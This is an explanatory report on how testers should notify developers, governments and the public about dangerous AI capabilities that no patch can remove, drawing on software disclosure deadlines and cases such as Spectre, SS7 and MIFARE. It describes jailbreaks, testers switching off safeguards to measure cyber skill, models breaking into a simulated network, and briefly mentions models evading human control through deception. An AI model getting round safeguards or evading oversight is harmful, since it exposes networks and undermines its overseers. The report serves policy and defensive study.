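# Notifying Governments of Dangerous AI Capabilities When No Fix Exists

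## What coordinated disclosure assumes, and what a capability finding is

Some AI models can do things that would seriously help a person who meant harm, such as breaking into a company's computer network with no human guidance. AI developers, private laboratories and government institutes test for such abilities. A tester who finds one has to decide whom to tell, how soon, and what to withhold. People who look for security holes in software have faced much the same decision for decades, and they have settled on a routine called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately, waits for a repair, and then publishes. Proposals for handling dangerous AI capabilities often start from that routine, but it depends on a repair, and a dangerous capability often has none.

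This report refers throughout to two government testing bodies. The American one, part of the Commerce Department, was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by the autumn of 2026 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). CAISI evaluates advanced models and, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, has a role in the Trump administration's plans for testing them before release. The British government set up its counterpart in 2023, which has been called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) since February 2025. Its staff test frontier models, the most capable of their day, and often get access before launch, as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) describes.

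### One bug, from discovery to publication

Suppose a researcher discovers that a home router's login page lets in anyone who leaves the password blank and types a particular symbol as the user name. She is the finder, and she writes privately to the company that makes the router, the vendor, with the model number and the steps to reproduce the fault. The vendor's engineers reproduce it, decide how urgent it is relative to their other work, and write a patch, a small piece of replacement code. Meanwhile, she and the vendor keep the fault secret for an agreed period, the embargo, which commonly lasts weeks or a few months. Once the patch is ready, they publish an advisory that describes the fault and tells owners where to get the patch, and the owners install it.

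If the vendor doesn't answer, or if six other companies have bought the same faulty login code, the researcher can turn to a coordinator, a body that receives reports and passes them to those who can act. The CERT Coordination Center, at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has done this work since 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*.

*The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* argues that announcing a vulnerability without a specific remedy can give attackers the advantage until a remedy arrives. Once a patch exists, the announcement does more good than harm, because owners who don't hear about the patch won't install it. Some researchers refuse to wait and practise full disclosure, publishing every detail at once, with or without the vendor's consent. The guide also warns that a leak becomes more likely with each added party and each extra week, and that if one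 person can find a bug, someone else can too.

They also reduce the process to two questions that everyone involved keeps asking: what should I do about this, and who else needs to know what, and when? The process ends when the answers are "nothing" and "nobody".

Coordinated disclosure works for a router flaw because of several facts that usually go unstated. One company is responsible for the product and can change it. The flaw is a defect, so the vendor can remove it without making the router work any worse. The people at risk own the routers and can fix them by installing the patch. Under these conditions, secrecy stops protecting anyone at roughly the point when most owners have had a fair chance to update.

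Software often does not fully fit these assumptions. Companies build products from other companies' components, some vendors never reply, and many owners never install updates. Still, the finder of an ordinary bug can usually identify who should fix it and describe what a fix would look like.

### Capability findings and safeguard flaws

A capability finding is evidence that a model can do something hazardous. The finder may be the developer's own test team, a contractor, a government tester, a rival firm or an unaffiliated researcher.

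Writers on the subject have relied on Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump rescinded in January 2025, to define the hazard. The order described a "dual-use foundation model" as an AI model capable of "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk" to security, including economic security, or to public health or safety. For example, a model might substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks by automating the discovery and exploitation of security holes across a wide range of targets, or evade human control through deception or obfuscation. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) adopted this wording as its definition of a dual-use capability, and the definition remains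 serviceable even though the order no longer has force.

However, it leaves open how far a barrier must fall before the drop counts as substantial. O'Brien and colleagues interviewed 66 experts, many of whom independently complained that the definitions in use were too vague. A company that cannot tell whether a result counts may report everything to avoid liability, overwhelming the people who read the reports. Or it may report nothing, for fear that the legal protections for reporting do not cover the case.

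A safeguard flaw is a weakness in the protections around a model. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and they add filters that catch such requests or the answers to them. A jailbreak is a trick that gets past these protections, sometimes just by wording the request differently. It resembles the router bug quite closely, because it breaks a rule that somebody set. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI flaw in similar terms, as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit policy, for instance on safety or security. The developer can sometimes block the trick with further training or a better filter. If the model runs only on the developer's own servers, every user gets the fix at once, which a router company can't expect.

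Blocking a jailbreak does not remove the capability it exposed, because the capability is part of what the model has learned. UK AISI tests safeguards and capabilities separately. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains that developers use safeguards to keep users from reaching certain capabilities, so a tester who wants to measure a capability may first have to get around the safeguard. The resulting finding can include both a jailbreak that the developer could soon block and a capability that will remain afterward.

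The evidence also differs. Testing the researcher's steps shows whether they open the router, while a capability finding is usually a success rate on a set of test tasks. That rate depends on how hard the testers tried, including how they worded the prompts, what tools they connected to the model and whether they gave it extra training. UK AISI's staff acknowledge that they have a long way to go before they could claim to measure what a well-motivated attacker would get out of a model. For the worst harms, they use stand-in tasks because testing the real thing would be dangerous.

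Irregular, a private evaluator, tested OpenAI's model on real software and hardware in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The model solved 39% of the challenges Irregular rated hard, compared with 17% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and none in the hardest tier, which Irregular calls elite. These results are useful, but they don't identify any code that a vendor's engineer could correct.

### A cyber finding

The most recent public example from a government tester dates from 1 December 2026. UK AISI's cyber team had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network of a fictional company that holds sensitive commercial research. In earlier exercises of this kind, the team had planted a route for an attacker to find, but this time it planted none. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the team predicted no model released in 2026 would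 get through.

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulation in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The network had no human defenders, and a setup error started the models further inside it than the team intended, though without login credentials. The result is therefore weak evidence about breaking in from outside, which UK AISI plans to test separately. Its staff still consider the result a lower bound on what the models can do, because they saw the models carry out original security research of a kind they had not seen before.

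The router routine does not fit the finding in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The paper states that the testers switched off the cyber safeguards before testing, so the finding contains no safeguard flaw and OpenAI has nothing to patch. The testers measured skill at reading unfamiliar systems, guessing at a weakness and writing code to test the guess. Customers pay for much the same skill when they use the model to write and check software, and it is hard to see how a developer could remove one without the other.

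A dangerous capability also has no single responsible maker, although each particular model does. On UK AISI's expert-level cyber tasks earlier in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%, a gap within the margin of error, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A finder who told only one of those companies would have left a similar capability in the other's model. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run and which their makers cannot withdraw once released, may have comparable skills in 2027, according to a British forecast reported in Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*.

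The people in danger, meanwhile, are mostly organisations with networks, not OpenAI's customers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber-defence agency, advised these organisations to treat any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as out of date, take legacy systems offline, cut unnecessary internet access, patch within hours and monitor continuously. This advice is sensible, but none of it changes the model. Peter Haigh, a senior technologist at the centre, acknowledged as much when he said that only the urgency of the advice was new. The work also has no end date, so the danger from the finding has no expiry date.

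The cyber case is more hopeful than it first appears, because a model that finds unknown security holes finds them equally well for defenders who want to close them. In a scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a developer notices this capability partway through training and tells a government coordinator. Federal agencies then work with the developer to find and patch holes in critical infrastructure. A year later, a hostile state trains an equally capable model and attacks, but achieves very little.

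The scenario's happy ending is invented, and it depends on that year. In 2025, UK AISI estimated from internal tests that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier. By mid-2026 it found that the gap had narrowed further, though its staff would not predict whether open models will match the latest jumps in capability. If the lag stays that short, the agencies would have to finish patching in well under the time the scenario gives them.

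### A biology finding

O'Brien and colleagues also sketch a biological case in which someone improves an open-source biodesign tool (software that helps researchers design biological molecules). The improved version meaningfully helps anyone designing a pathogen.

Suppose that a university group wrote the original, a second group improved it, and copies now sit on computers in thirty countries. The finder can write to both groups, but neither can recall the copies. Neither group has made a mistake in the ordinary sense, since advances in such tools may also help people develop vaccines. The general population is at risk and has no equivalent of a software patch until somebody develops, tests and manufactures a vaccine or a drug.

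The closest thing to a patch is order screening by DNA synthesis companies, which make genetic material to order and had no part in making the tool. O'Brien and colleagues suggest screening that does not rely only on resemblance to known pathogens, which matters here because a newly designed pathogen might not resemble any known one. Even good screening would protect people only where the companies use it.

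Secrecy also matters more when the tool is free to download. O'Brien and colleagues argue that defenders get time to prepare only if malicious actors do not know of the capability or cannot access a model that has it. If attackers learn of a capability in GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI can still restrict access because it controls the servers and the safeguards. With a free download, defenders have time only until attackers learn of the capability. A public warning that named the tool would tell attackers which one to download.

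### Whom to tell, and when

A finder can notify the developer, a government or the public. The developer can tighten safeguards, restrict who uses the model, delay a release or guard the model's parameters against theft. If the developer is itself the finder, the choice is between the other two. A government can warn its own agencies, order tests of rival companies' models, put pressure on DNA synthesis firms and alert allied states, but only if someone tells it. In 2024, O'Brien and colleagues found that companies feared leaks of their trade secrets and that there was no clear place in the US government to send a voluntary report, so they proposed a central clearinghouse. Telling the public reaches the network administrators whom no agency will think to call, but it also reaches attackers.

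Finders often do not know where to report. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems for AI flaws and incidents and found that the systems differ in what they accept, and that recipients rarely pass a report on to others it concerns. Several of the systems accept only vulnerabilities, and a capability that breaks no rule does not clearly count as one.

Because the router flaw could be patched, it made sense to tell the vendor first and then everyone else. Without a patch, the finder has to choose an order. She could tell all three recipients on the same day, or tell a government months before the public and hope it uses the time. The head start helps only while attackers lack either the knowledge or the access, and she cannot know how long that will last, because it depends on leaks, theft, and what other developers are about to release.

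## How a software embargo gets its deadline

The finder of an ordinary software bug cannot know how long it will stay secret either. Many finders therefore set the embargo's end date in their first message to the vendor, and on that date they publish what they know, whether or not the vendor has a patch.

### The rules in force

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) discloses a vulnerability 45 days after it receives a report, with or without a patch. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, evidence of attacks or an especially serious threat will probably bring the date forward, while a repair that involves changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system will push it back. Vendors can negotiate, but CERT/CC makes the final decision. Its guidance for vendors counts the 45 days from its first attempt to contact them, so a vendor gains no time by not replying.

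Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in Google's and other companies' products, followed its *90+30 policy* from 2021 until November 2026. The policy gave a vendor 90 days to ship a patch. If the vendor did so, the team waited another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users had time to install the patch. A vendor that needed longer could ask for 14 extra days if it committed to shipping a patch within them. For flaws that attackers were already using, the deadline was 7 days and the extension was 3.

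In July 2025 Project Zero added an early announcement to its process. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it would name the vendor, the product and the date the deadline expired, but give no technical details. The team's Tim Willis (2025) explained that flaws often sit in components, such as chip drivers, that other companies build into their own devices. The component's maker may have a fix ready long before those companies pass it on, and with an early announcement they know to expect one. Willis thought this would not help attackers, because everyone already assumes that complex software has flaws.

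Project Zero replaced its 90+30 policy on 13 November 2026. Under the new policy, the team publishes the details of a flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor has fixed it (Help Net Security, *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*, 2026). The deadline shortens to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. The change removes the extra 30 days and the 14-day extension, although hardware flaws may still get more time. Flaws under attack remain an exception and fall under Google's general disclosure policy.

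Finders can also refer to an international standard, ISO/IEC 29147 (ISO, 2018), which ISO reviewed and confirmed in 2024. It contains requirements and recommendations for vendors on disclosing vulnerabilities in their products. Since it addresses vendors, a deadline that puts pressure on them has to come from the finder's own policy.

These policies vary widely. The Zero Day Initiative, a Trend Micro programme that buys flaws from researchers and passes them to vendors, generally allows 120 days. If a patch doesn't work, it allows 30, 60 or 90 days, depending on severity, according to TechTarget's *Zero Day Initiative launches new bug disclosure timelines* (2022). VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* also sets 120 days, but allows no extensions and drops to 7 days if attackers are using the flaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*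 reports that Anthropic, whose Claude models now find bugs in other companies' software, will allow 30 days for serious bugs and 45 for the rest, starting with reports made on 1 January 2027. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) leaves timelines open-ended by default, but the company keeps the right to publish if it judges that the public interest requires it.

Finders set these deadlines by judgement rather than by formula. CERT/CC thinks 45 days is already hard for a large organisation to meet and that a shorter deadline wouldn't help. Project Zero wanted a deadline that was ambitious but achievable. Each weighs the vendor's need for time against the chance that somebody else will find the same bug, and AI has raised that chance. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and it expects attackers to benefit in the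 same way.

Anthropic and Project Zero disagree about whether a worse bug deserves a shorter deadline. Project Zero correctly argues that severity affects how much harm a flaw does, but not how likely attackers are to find it. But expected harm depends on both, so it seems reasonable to set a shorter deadline for the worse bug. Project Zero also says it reports only serious flaws, which is a better reason for a single deadline.

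### When the patch is early, late or never comes

The table shows when the technical details become public if the vendor receives the report on day 0. CERT/CC's dates are its defaults, without any negotiated changes.

| Patch ships | CERT/CC | Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | Project Zero since November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 20 | Day 45 | Day 50 | Day 90 |
| Day 83 | Day 45 | Day 113 | Day 90 |
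| Day 100, with an agreed extension | Day 45 | Day 120 | Day 90 |
| Day 150 | Day 45 | Day 90 | Day 90 |
| Never | Day 45 | Day 90 | Day 90 |

Project Zero's new rule gives a fast vendor's customers more time to install a patch. If the patch ships on day 20, they have 70 days to install it before the details are published, compared with 30 under the old rule. If it ships on day 83, they have only a week. Once the deadline falls to 30 days, the details of a flaw patched on day 83 would be public for 53 days before the patch existed.

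An embargo can end before its date if attackers start using the flaw, somebody else publishes it, or the vendor refuses to fix it. When a vendor refuses, Google Project Zero (2019) treats the report as an ordinary bug and publishes it with an assessment of the vendor's reasons. Even a patch can reveal the flaw, because attackers can compare the old code with the new. Project Zero dropped its 30-day wait partly because language models have made that comparison much faster.

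An embargo can end almost at once if other people independently find the same flaw. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how this happened in 2026, when a five-day embargo on a flaw in Linux, the open-source operating system, collapsed within hours.

### The full-disclosure dispute

In the early 1990s, CERT/CC generally kept a flaw secret until the vendor had a fix. Many researchers thought this let vendors take as long as they liked. Some of them moved to Bugtraq, a mailing list started in 1993, where members posted full details of flaws, often with working attack code. They argued that administrators had a right to know what was wrong with their systems, and that vendors acted only when embarrassed. Critics replied that the same posts armed people who could never have found the flaws themselves.

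CERT/CC moved toward the Bugtraq side in October 2000, when it announced the 45-day rule on Bugtraq (CERT/CC, 2000). It still justifies the rule in much the same way, arguing that if no responsible body publishes flaws, the people who find them often feel they must do it themselves to force vendors to act. The rule gave finders a reason to bring their findings to a coordinator, since the coordinator would publish too.

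Not everyone liked the compromise. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Government Technology that waiting helped attackers because "the bad guys don't need 45 days", though he conceded that the centre could hardly satisfy both camps. Elias Levy, who moderated Bugtraq, attributed the change to younger staff who had grown up with full disclosure. Corey Cohen, a member of the centre's technical staff, said the aim was to publish information about a wider range of flaws. A year later Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, called the publication of attack code "information anarchy".

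For more than a decade before Project Zero, Google's researchers reported flaws privately and let vendors choose the date. Many fixes took over six months and some never came, so Project Zero began in 2014 with a 90-day limit. It soon published flaws in Apple and Microsoft products that the companies had not fixed in time. After the resulting controversy, the team added the 14-day extension but kept the threat of publication, according to MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015). One reason for the extension was that a vendor's monthly update could fall two days after the deadline.

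### What the threat does to a vendor's costs

A finder cannot order a company to write a patch, but she can publish without its permission. An invented example shows why this matters.

A company sells controllers for office door locks, and a finder reports a flaw that lets a stranger open the doors remotely. A patch would cost the company $200,000, mostly because it would have to take engineers off its next product. If it does nothing, there is a 5% chance that a thief discovers the flaw unaided within a year. The resulting thefts would cost the company $2 million in refunds and lost contracts, and its customers $10 million.

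Without a deadline, waiting costs the company 5% of $2 million, or $100,000. That is less than the price of the patch, so the company waits. If it also counted its customers' losses, which make up most of the total, waiting would cost 5% of $12 million, or $600,000, much more than the patch.

Now the finder promises to publish after 90 days. If the company misses the date, its customers will read that it knew about the flaw for three months and did nothing, and the company expects to lose $150,000 of business. Waiting now costs $250,000, so the company writes the patch.

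I have assumed here that publication makes a theft no more likely.

That matches Project Zero's view that publishing a few unfixed bugs barely helps attackers, because most attacks chain several flaws together, and anyone who can build such a chain could usually find another bug. If so, most of the pressure comes from embarrassment. If publication instead raised the chance of a theft to 10%, waiting would cost $350,000, and the company would have more reason to act.

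The threat also has to be believable. If the company thinks there is an even chance the finder will back down, waiting costs it only $175,000 on average, and it goes back to doing nothing. This helps explain why finders who set deadlines grant so few exceptions. By Project Zero's count in July 2025, Google had extended the deadline in 10 of 2,103 cases.

Since September 2021, Chinese law has barred researchers in China from publishing a flaw's details before a fix is available, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), so they can't use the threat of publication to press a vendor to patch. Vendors must report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days. They may still feel pressure to patch, but it has to come from the ministry.

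### Evidence on patch speed

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) is the best-known attempt to measure whether vendors patch sooner once a flaw is public. An earlier conference version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (2006), combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that hosted Bugtraq. It estimated that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and that immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and were slower to patch flaws that CERT/CC had not handled.

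The estimate is less secure than it looks because the flaws were not assigned to secrecy or publication at random. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) re-examined the data from 2001 to 2003 and found that, in the raw figures, the public flaws stayed unpatched for longer. The blog's explanation is that finders tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and vendors deal with those first.

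To separate the two effects, the blog fitted a Cox model, which estimates how the chance of a patch arriving at any moment depends on several factors, here including severity, year and vendor type. It concluded that patches for privately reported flaws took about 35% longer on average, with a gap of about 90% for minor flaws and 13% for severe ones. But the model fitted the data poorly, and the average gap was 63% in a revised version.

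The direction of the result is also a problem. In this kind of model, a positive coefficient normally means that patches arrive sooner, and the blog's average coefficient for private reporting is positive. Unless the variable is labelled backwards in the blog, this output suggests that private reports got faster patches. The re-analysis therefore cannot confirm the original finding, though it does show how much the result depends on the adjustment for severity.

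Both analyses also measure what happens after publication, but a deadline is meant to prompt a fix before it. Project Zero's record covers that earlier period. Between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days. They fixed 238 of the other 298, or four-fifths, during the 14-day extension, and the team published the remaining 60 without a patch. So many fixes in those two weeks are hard to explain unless vendors were working toward the deadline.

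Still, Google is measuring its own results here, and it has no comparison group of similar flaws reported without a deadline. Some vendors have also prioritized Project Zero's reports over others that had no deadline. Part of the gain may therefore have come from delaying fixes for more serious bugs whose finders set no deadline.

Some vendors miss the deadline anyway. On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed six reports that had passed their deadline without a fix. Five of them concerned Google's own Android and Pixel products, and the oldest two had been open for more than seven months. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI in vulnerability research, the median fix at the Zero Day Initiative took 148 days in the latest quarter, past the 120-day limit, though that figure rests on only 28 cases. Google's Chrome team has become faster at fixing bugs reported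 by outsiders, with a median of 50 days in 2020 to 2023 and between 36 and 45 days in 2026.

### A vendor that cannot patch

The lock company gave in because it could buy a $200,000 patch. Without that option, it would face the $250,000 cost whatever it did, and the finder's date would determine only when its customers, and any thieves, found out. Project Zero faced a milder form of this problem with Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of computer processors, which it held back for 216 days.

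A deadline can work for a jailbreak, which the developer can usually block, but a dangerous capability has no fix that the developer could release within 90 days. A finder might instead set a deadline for restricting access or postponing a release, but she would first have to specify how much restriction or delay would be enough. She would also have to be free to publish her findings, which a tester under contract to the developer may not be.

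## Hardware and protocol flaws that no patch could fix

Security researchers have several times found flaws that nobody could repair in products people already owned, and they still had to decide whom to tell and when to publish. The best-documented case involves computer processors. The others involve the telephone network, a travel card and a car key.

### Spectre and Meltdown

When a processor would otherwise sit idle, it guesses which instructions a program will need next and runs them early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the result, but the data it fetched stays for a while in the cache, a small, fast memory. An attacker's program can time its own reads to work out what is in the cache. The Meltdown attack lets a program read the operating system's memory, while Spectre lets it steer the processor into wrong guesses that expose another program's data. Either way, the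 attacker may obtain passwords or encryption keys.

The makers had built the guessing into their chips to make them faster, so they could not simply remove it. Art Manion, an analyst at the CERT Coordination Center, told a Senate hearing that only newly designed chips would fully resolve most of the flaws (*Written Testimony of Art Manion*, 2018).

Google's Project Zero reported the problem to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017 (Horn, 2018). Arm sells processor designs rather than chips. According to *Testimony of Joyce Kim* (Kim, 2018), within ten days it warned the customers who build their own versions, but those who use its finished designs heard only in January 2018. Intel worked first with a small group of companies, then told some computer makers and cloud providers on condition that they kept quiet until 9 January 2018. According to Intel (2018), Project Zero set that date by extending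 its usual 90-day deadline after consulting the companies.

The companies chose the date to give themselves time to prepare mitigations, measures that make an attack harder without removing the flaw, but the flaws became public six days early. Manion dates the first public hints to November 2017, and news organisations were reporting on the flaws by 2 January, according to AppleInsider's *Congress questions Apple, others over decision to keep Meltdown and Spectre details*. Outsiders had noticed operating-system developers preparing patches for what looked like a serious processor flaw, according to SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers*. Project Zero published on 3 January, seven months after its report.

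The work on the mitigations revealed the flaw. This is hard to avoid when many companies must change their products at once, because some of them do that work in public. Manion thought a long embargo was unlikely to hold in a case this large. Still, Intel could say that significant mitigations were in place when the news broke, which would not have been true if the leak had come in July.

#### What the mitigations cost

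To defend against Meltdown, operating systems began keeping their own memory in a separate map from the one ordinary programs use. The processor then has to switch maps every time a program asks the operating system to do something, such as open a file. Defending against one form of Spectre required new microcode (low-level instructions that Intel could load onto existing chips) and software that developers had to change and recompile.

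Prout, Arcand and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Impact of Spectre and Meltdown*, measured how much the mitigations slowed a supercomputer at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. With every mitigation on, opening network connections took about 15% longer, or 21% with the laboratory's own firewall running. Writing to a local disk one byte at a time, a deliberately bad case, slowed by about 50%. Two programs that mostly do arithmetic slowed by 21% and 16%. Most of that loss remained when the team switched off the software measures and kept only the new microcode, so an owner who cared more about speed than security could not easily get the old performance back.

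Newer chips recovered some of this. Behrens (2022), in *Understanding and Improving the Performance of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks*, found that hardware fixes had cut the slowdown tenfold for work that relies heavily on the operating system, but had hardly changed it for JavaScript, the language of web pages. Meltdown has proved manageable, but Spectre has not. Randal (2023), in *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War*, argues that the commonly used mitigations, even combined, protect against only a small subset of the known variants. Chips with the flaw were still in use around the world more than five years after it was published.

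Some of the first updates caused new problems. Intel's microcode made machines unstable, and a Windows update stopped some AMD computers from starting. Microsoft's first Meltdown update for Windows 7 let any user read the operating system's memory and take complete control of the computer, which was worse than the flaw it addressed. Manion blamed these problems on the complexity of the chips and, in some cases, the lack of lead time. He advised operators of safety-critical systems not to install the updates without significant testing, and doubted that individual users would gain much from them. The flaws were most dangerous to cloud companies, whose customers run their own code on shared machines.

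#### The complaint in Congress

In January 2018 the House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote to Apple, Amazon, AMD, Arm, Google, Intel and Microsoft about the Spectre and Meltdown flaws. It asked why the companies had kept the flaws secret, whether they had told US-CERT, the federal government's computer emergency team, and whether they had considered the effect on hospitals and power companies. The committee also questioned embargoes in general, according to CyberScoop's *Congress wants answers on embargo of Spectre and Meltdown information*.

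All seven companies replied, and none had told US-CERT or the CERT Coordination Center before the flaws became public. The Senate Commerce Committee (2018) complained in its own letters that "a handful of Chinese customers but not the United States government" had been told early. At the July hearing its chairman, John Thune, named Huawei among the Chinese manufacturers that knew. According to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Slam Private Sector for Meltdown and Spectre Secrecy* (2018), he also said that IBM had reported contacting the US government in advance. The complaint was therefore correct about the seven companies the House had questioned, but not about IBM, which also makes affected processors. MeriTalk also reports that Arm told the government before publication, but Kim's testimony makes clear that this applied only to a later flaw, Variant 4.

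Intel defended its silence by saying it had seen no sign that attackers were using the flaws. It thought the risk to industrial control systems was low because they rarely run unfamiliar code. It also argued that their operators could not have helped write the mitigations, and that telling them would have made a leak more likely. Intel had planned to brief governments shortly before 9 January.

Most of this is reasonable if the only purpose of early notice is to get a patch written sooner. Manion answered that notice also reduces surprise. Many organisations first learned of the flaws from the news and spent considerable effort working out whether they were in danger, while other, perhaps more urgent, security work waited. He knew of no leak by the government's response teams, although a few of the organisations his centre had notified over 30 years had leaked. His centre works closely with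 the Department of Homeland Security, so he was not a neutral witness, but Intel offered no contrary example.

Intel's plan to brief governments in the last days of the embargo would fail if the flaws leaked first. Microsoft had a programme that gave qualified governments five days' notice of a disclosure, but the flaws leaked six days early, before that notice was due.

It is less clear which government the companies should have told. Manion reported that vendors worry about fairness because they sell to many governments, and a government may be both their customer and their regulator. Sri Sridharan of the Florida Center for Cybersecurity asked which American agency the researchers should have called, listing Homeland Security, the National Security Agency, the military and the FBI. The blog post *Hearing "Complex Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities"* (2018) reproduces his question, which the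 hearing did not settle. Telling Huawei may have been necessary, as Thune conceded, because Intel depends on computer makers to deliver its updates. China's two-day reporting rule for vendors, in force since 2021, would make the decision to tell Huawei harder now.

The companies changed their behaviour without a new law. Arm flew its chief architect to Washington to brief Homeland Security on Variant 4 before publication, and Thune said several companies had told the government about new variants more than a month ahead.

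### SS7

Telephone companies use a set of messages called Signalling System No. 7 (SS7) to connect calls, deliver texts and find customers who are travelling. Engineers designed it in the 1970s, when a small number of mostly state-owned companies ran the networks and had little reason to distrust one another. A network therefore tended to accept a message from any other network without checking whether the sender had a legitimate reason to send it.

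Suppose a thief has tricked a bank customer into revealing her password, but the bank also texts a code to her phone before it will release any money. The thief buys access to SS7 through a small foreign operator. He sends her network a false message that her phone has just connected to his network abroad. Her network accepts the message and forwards her texts to him, including the code.

No company owned SS7, so anyone who found a flaw in it had no vendor to notify and nobody who could accept a deadline for fixing it. In December 2008 the German researcher Tobias Engel showed how to locate phones at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Berlin. At the same conference in 2014, he and Karsten Nohl showed how to intercept calls and texts. In 2016, for the American television programme *60 Minutes*, Nohl tracked the phone of US congressman Ted Lieu and recorded his calls,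 with Lieu's consent and using only his phone number.

In January 2017, thieves used the method to redirect German bank customers' texts and empty their accounts, the operator O2-Telefónica confirmed. This was more than eight years after Engel's first talk and two years after the talks on interception. Metro Bank in Britain acknowledged a similar attack in 2019.

Switching SS7 off would have cut off calls, texts and roaming for a large part of the world. Operators instead installed filters that reject implausible messages, such as a foreign network's request for the location of a customer who is at home. Their trade body, the GSMA, wrote guidance on what to filter. Customers and banks could also stop relying on texts for security codes. In 2017 the US standards agency, NIST, classed codes sent over the phone network as a "restricted" form of identification, which federal agencies may use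 only if they accept the risk and offer an alternative.

Regulators moved slowly. In August 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission encouraged carriers to adopt an advisory group's recommendations but did not require them to. In March 2024, it was still asking carriers what they had done. The incentives resemble those of the lock company. A carrier pays for the filter, while a bank or its customer loses the money. A finder also could not threaten to publish the flaw, because it was already public.

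Keeping SS7's weaknesses quiet would have protected few people, because surveillance companies were already selling governments the means to track phones through SS7, as *The Washington Post* reported in 2014. The public learned from the talks what those companies' customers already knew. But publication alone did not bring a repair, and the thefts of 2017 showed that attackers had as much time to exploit the weaknesses as carriers had to fix them.

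### The MIFARE Classic card

The MIFARE Classic is a contactless chip made by the Dutch company NXP, which had sold more than a billion of them. London's Oyster card, the new Dutch national travel card and the passes to many government buildings all used it. The card and reader each prove that they know a secret key, using a cipher that NXP kept secret. In December 2007 Nohl and Henryk Plötz showed that they had reconstructed much of the cipher by photographing the chip's circuits under a microscope. Researchers at Radboud University in Nijmegen then worked out the rest and learned to clone cards.

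The researchers told the Dutch government first, on 7 March 2008, because the flaw could let an intruder into its buildings. Government experts came to the university the next day to check the attack. The researchers told NXP and the travel card's operator over the following days. On 12 March the interior minister, Guusje ter Horst, informed parliament, and the university announced the flaw publicly. The researchers held back the full method for a paper due at a conference in October.

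In the meantime the government tightened checks at its buildings and began replacing passes. NXP could sell a stronger chip but could not alter the cards already in use. Transport companies relied on their central computers to spot cards whose balance did not match the records, and they gradually replaced the old cards. London began issuing cards with a different chip at the end of 2009.

NXP sued to stop the October paper. A judge in Arnhem refused to block it on 18 July 2008, holding that freedom of expression protected scientific publication and that NXP's losses came from making and selling a flawed chip, not from the paper. The paper appeared on schedule, seven months after the warning.

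The Dutch travel card still used the old chip in 2011, when journalists showed that a cheap card reader and free software could add credit to it. The delay had given the card's operator time to replace the chip, but the operator had not done so. The warning worked much better for the government buildings, where the owner of the doors was also the first to be told.

### The Megamos injunction

Flavio Garcia and Roel Verdult, two of the Nijmegen researchers, later studied a car key chip called Megamos Crypto with Barış Ege. A car with an immobiliser will not start unless the chip in the key answers a coded question correctly. Volkswagen, Audi, Porsche and other brands used Megamos. The researchers found ways to recover the secret stored in the key.

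The researchers told the chip's Swiss maker, EM Microelectronic, in November 2012, nine months before they planned to present a paper in Washington. Volkswagen went to the High Court in London, where Mr Justice Birss granted an interim injunction on 25 June 2013 that barred publication of the cipher until a full trial. The researchers would not publish the paper without the cipher, so they withdrew it.

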